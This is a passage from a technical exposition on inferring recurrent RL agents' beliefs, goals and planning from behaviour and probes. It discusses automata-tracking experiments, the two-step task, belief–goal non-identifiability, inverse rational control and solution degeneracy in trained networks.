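Rewards alone cannot show whether an agent that does badly has the state available. In *ends_with_1000*, where the sequence has to end with those four symbols, the agent scored only 0.41, although the probe gap was +0.62. In *mined_ean*, a 20-state automaton that Allchin extracted from barcode-checking code, the agent scored about 0.18 and the probe gap was +0.03. Both agents did badly, but only the first had the state available. Comparing action probabilities after chosen histories might reveal more, though only if the first agent's actions depend on the state it carries.

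Perception gaps were most common in permutation automata, where no symbol ever takes two different states to the same next state. In parity, for example, a 1 swaps "even" and "odd" and a 0 leaves both unchanged. An agent must track such an automaton from the first symbol to the last. But if the automaton only records whether the last symbol was a 0, each new symbol makes all earlier ones irrelevant. Allchin suggests that permutation automata are hard to learn because random symbols hide the effect of early actions on the reward. In the parity task, a single random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did before, unless the agent later reacts to that symbol.

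Allchin tested this pattern by generating 153 new automata and training five agents on each. The probe counts as failing on an automaton if it achieves, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing.

| Automata | Failed the probe | Passed, reward below 0.85 | Passed, reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

A non-linear probe still failed on 103 of the 106 automata that failed the linear one. Of the 28 automata with a reward of 0.85 or more, 26 passed the linear probe, so high reward was good evidence of state tracking in this sample. Low reward was less informative, since 21 of the other 125 also passed. These proportions depend on the mix of automata, and Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata and left out tasks that random play almost solves. In Alver and Precup's bandit, a win-stay,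 lose-shift strategy earns the maximum reward without any network state, so high reward there would not be evidence of state tracking.

Allchin also shows how reward can prove that an agent uses memory. In one task, the sequence is an eight-digit binary number that must be divisible by 7, and the agent chooses each digit with probability 0.8. The best policy that remembers only the last digit reaches 0.71 of the optimum. The limit is 0.76 with two digits and 0.96 with four. An agent that reliably scores 0.90 must therefore use more than the last two digits. This is the same argument as the one from the minimal state machine, but it uses reward instead of individual choices.

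Allchin also edited the network's activity along the probe's direction and checked whether the preferred action changed to suit the new state. In seven agents trained with an additional prediction loss, it did in 32% to 68% of cases, against 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five agents trained on reward alone to make the sequence end with 101, it did in 4% to 47% of cases, against 4% to 7% for random edits. Two of these five responded no more to the probe-direction edit than to a random one. The state was decodable in this task too, so whether an agent acts on a decodable state can vary from one training run to the next.

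### A behavioural signature of planning

Neuroscientists have tried to identify internal processes from behaviour with the two-step task, which should distinguish two kinds of learner. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A model-based learner predicts where each action is likely to lead and uses this to choose the best one. In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent begins each episode by choosing between two actions. Action 1 leads to place X with probability 0.75 and to place Y with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. One of the places gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities stay fixed for the whole trial.

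The episodes that distinguish model-free from model-based learning are those with a rare transition. Suppose the agent takes action 1, which rarely leads to Y, but this time it reaches Y and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 1. A model-based learner switches to action 2, which leads to Y more often. Wang and colleagues' recurrent agent showed the model-based pattern, although they had trained it with a model-free algorithm.

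However, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that agents that never look ahead can produce the same pattern. One of them, "reward-as-cue", always takes action 1 after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and otherwise takes action 2. This is win-stay, lose-shift applied to places instead of actions. In Wang and colleagues' version, this rule would earn 0.66 per episode, while an agent that knew the better place would earn 0.70.

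The other, the "latent-state" agent, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that X is the better place, and has a fixed rule that says which action to take in each case. It has an exact belief state but does no planning. A planner with the same belief would make the same choices. If b is the probability that X is better, looking ahead gives action 1 an advantage of

(0.75 − 0.25) × [(0.1 + 0.8b) − (0.9 − 0.8b)] = 0.4(2b − 1)

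which is positive exactly when b is above one half. The supposed signature of planning is therefore compatible with a belief and a plan, a belief without a plan, or neither. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task can produce it, and suspect that their network works this way.

Akam and colleagues also found that, in their simplified version of the task, a statistical error made even an ordinary model-free learner seem to take the type of transition into account. A learner that already strongly prefers the better action is more likely to choose it now, which makes a rewarded common transition more likely, and to choose it again next time. In the analysis, this lasting preference looks like a reaction to the last episode. The error disappeared when the analysis also included whether the agent had chosen the better action.

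More detailed tests can distinguish some of the candidates. The reward-as-cue agent's choices depend only on the last episode, whereas the influence of earlier episodes fades gradually for the latent-state and model-based agents. Akam and colleagues could also distinguish these two by fitting a model of each to the agents' choices. But their model-based agent learned the value of each place at a fixed rate, so the fit detects a difference in learning rather than planning. The same method would not distinguish the latent-state agent from a planner with an exact belief.

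Another option is to change the task, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. There, the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so the reward-as-cue rule fails because a reward in X no longer indicates which action to take next. But an agent could still succeed without planning if it had a belief about both the rewards and the transitions, and a fixed action for each of the four combinations.

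### Different beliefs and goals, same behaviour

What an agent does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. The corridor gives a small example. Agent A thinks the goal is equally likely to be at either end, and values it at 10 in both places. Agent B is 80% sure that it is on the left, but values a goal on the left at 6.25 and one on the right at 25. Consider any plan that reaches the left end after m steps and the right end after n. With a discount factor γ, its expected value is

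A: 0.5 × 10γᵐ + 0.5 × 10γⁿ = 5γᵐ + 5γⁿ

B: 0.8 × 6.25γᵐ + 0.2 × 25γⁿ = 5γᵐ + 5γⁿ

The two agents rank all plans the same way, however long the two arms of the corridor are. Both also become certain of the goal's location when they reach an end, so their later choices don't distinguish them either.

The same trick works for any set of tasks. A policy's expected return is the sum over tasks of the task's probability times the policy's return in it. If we multiply each task's probability by a positive number chosen for that task, divide the task's rewards by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one, every policy's expected return changes by the same factor, so the same policy remains optimal. Savage's method for deriving degrees of belief from preferences avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every situation.

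Agents A and B are both rational, but if an observer cannot assume rationality, even more internal states could explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how well the agent pursues its goals, such as forgetfulness and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

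Armstrong and Mindermann argue that trying to rule out such explanations by preferring simple ones makes things worse, because some of the simplest are absurd. One is a planner that always produces the observed policy, combined with a reward of zero for everything. Another is an agent that looks only one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. A short program can construct either one from the policy, whereas a realistic account of a person's biases is long. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about goals or rationality that behaviour cannot supply.

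The experimenter knows the reward function used to train an agent, so agent B's strange preferences seem far-fetched. But an agent's effective goal may differ from its training reward. When the simulated ant of Houthooft and colleagues walked the wrong way, it could have had either a false belief or a different goal.

### What one gains by assuming rationality

One reply is to assume that the agent is rational and see how much an observer can then infer. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that an agent acts rationally according to its own, possibly mistaken, model of a POMDP. The observer knows the structure of the task and the agent's observations and actions, and must infer the agent's model, its reward function and its belief at each moment.

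The simulated agent collects food from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The agent gains 1 for food, and loses 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. In box 1, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the agent assumes 0.2 and 0.1.

A mistake like this shows up in the agent's timing. After the agent has opened a box, it knows that the box is empty. Ignoring the colours, the true probability that box 1 contains food again is 0.37 after three steps and 0.67 after ten, but the agent estimates 0.44 and 0.65. It therefore has reason to return too soon. A high penalty for travelling would instead make it reluctant to switch boxes at any time.

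The fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the agent's beliefs over time from the current guess about its model and rewards, and adjusting that guess to make the observed actions more likely. Because a perfectly rational agent would never choose a worse action, Wu and colleagues allow for some random choices. They report that the method recovered the simulated agent's model and rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* later extended the method to continuous situations and actions, with similar success. In the 2020 version, the observed agent is compared with a family of optimal agents trained under different assumptions.

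The method can identify beliefs because it excludes most alternatives in advance. For instance, it assumes that food is worth the same in both boxes, which rules out an agent like B. In these tests, the simulated agents also belonged to the family of rational agents that the method assumes. If the observed agent followed a simple rule instead, the method would still return the most similar rational agent, with a belief for every moment. An experimenter should therefore test whether simpler rules fit the behaviour as well as the rational agent does, as Akam and colleagues did.

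If an agent's internal activity is available, probes can also look for the beliefs inferred from its behaviour. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) infers beliefs from the behaviour of simulated agents that forage suboptimally, then looks for those beliefs and their dynamics in the agents' simulated neural activity. For a recurrent agent with a mistaken model of its task, the inferred beliefs would be a fairer standard than the exact posterior, because they allow the agent to be consistently wrong.

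### When does optimality make the belief unique?

If an agent is not just rational but actually optimal for a known objective, even stronger conclusions may follow. They do for networks that predict. With P and π again standing for the true and the predicted probability of a sequence, a network's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

Σ P(sequence) log [P(sequence)/π(sequence)]

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals P for every sequence. All optimal predictors therefore make the same predictions. For a coin with an unknown bias, the probabilities of all sequences of every length determine a unique distribution over the bias, so the predictions imply a unique belief. In other cases, different sets of environment states can lead to the same predictions, so the belief is unique only for a specified set of states.

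Reward does not have the same effect. In the dependent bandit, an agent with the two-coin belief pulls the same arms as one with the correct belief, so further training on the same task would not favour either. Policy-gradient methods do use logarithms of action probabilities, but they weight them by the return, which can make the sum above negative.

A wider range of choices can restore part of the result. Suppose the known payoff probability of the third arm varies from trial to trial. If an optimal agent values all rewards equally, the probability at which it switches to the third arm shows what it expects from arm 1. But training must include such choices. Otherwise, there is no reason to assume that the agent responds optimally to the known arm, and the switching point may only reflect how the network happens to generalise.

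### How much do equally good networks differ?

Different internal states can in theory produce the same behaviour, but training might always lead to the same one. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) investigated this with 3,400 networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. The networks learned by supervised training to store bits, generate sine waves, compare two pulses separated by a delay, or track a position. For each task and condition, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random weights until they reached the same low error.

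Networks with nearly the same training error still differed in how their activity changed over time. Their errors also differed when trials (or, in the pulse task, the delay) were twice as long as in training. Testing networks beyond their training conditions may therefore make some of the internal differences detectable from behaviour.

Other studies differ on how much solutions vary between networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings reach qualitatively different solutions, though these solutions fall into a handful of types. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), networks are biased toward simple solutions, and on many neuroscience tasks this bias is strong enough that different networks reach effectively the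 same solution.

These findings are compatible if networks share what the task requires and differ in the rest. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) examines a diverse set of networks that have to remember an angle. All of them developed a continuous set of states along which their activity drifts only slowly, as remembering an angle requires. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the units behind one rhythm stayed largely independent of the units behind the other rhythms across training runs, while the relations among those other units varied. The paper suggests that the task constrains the independence more tightly than it constrains these relations.

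All of these networks learned from examples of correct output, so reinforcement learners may vary more or less than they do. The five agents that Allchin trained on the same automaton differed in whether edits to the decoded state affected their actions. Hennig and colleagues' networks learned from reward signals but did not act. Those with two units estimated value as well as larger ones, but a linear read-out recovered the belief less accurately from them.

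Huang and colleagues' most useful result for behavioural tests is that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike. When they added more inputs and outputs, the networks' errors on longer trials also became more alike, even though their weights became less alike. A longer delay in the pulse task had the same effect, as did requiring the networks to report how much the two pulses differed as well as which was larger. The corresponding change for a bandit agent would be to train it to report each arm's expected payoff as well as choose an arm, which would force it to distinguish (3, 1) from (13, 11).
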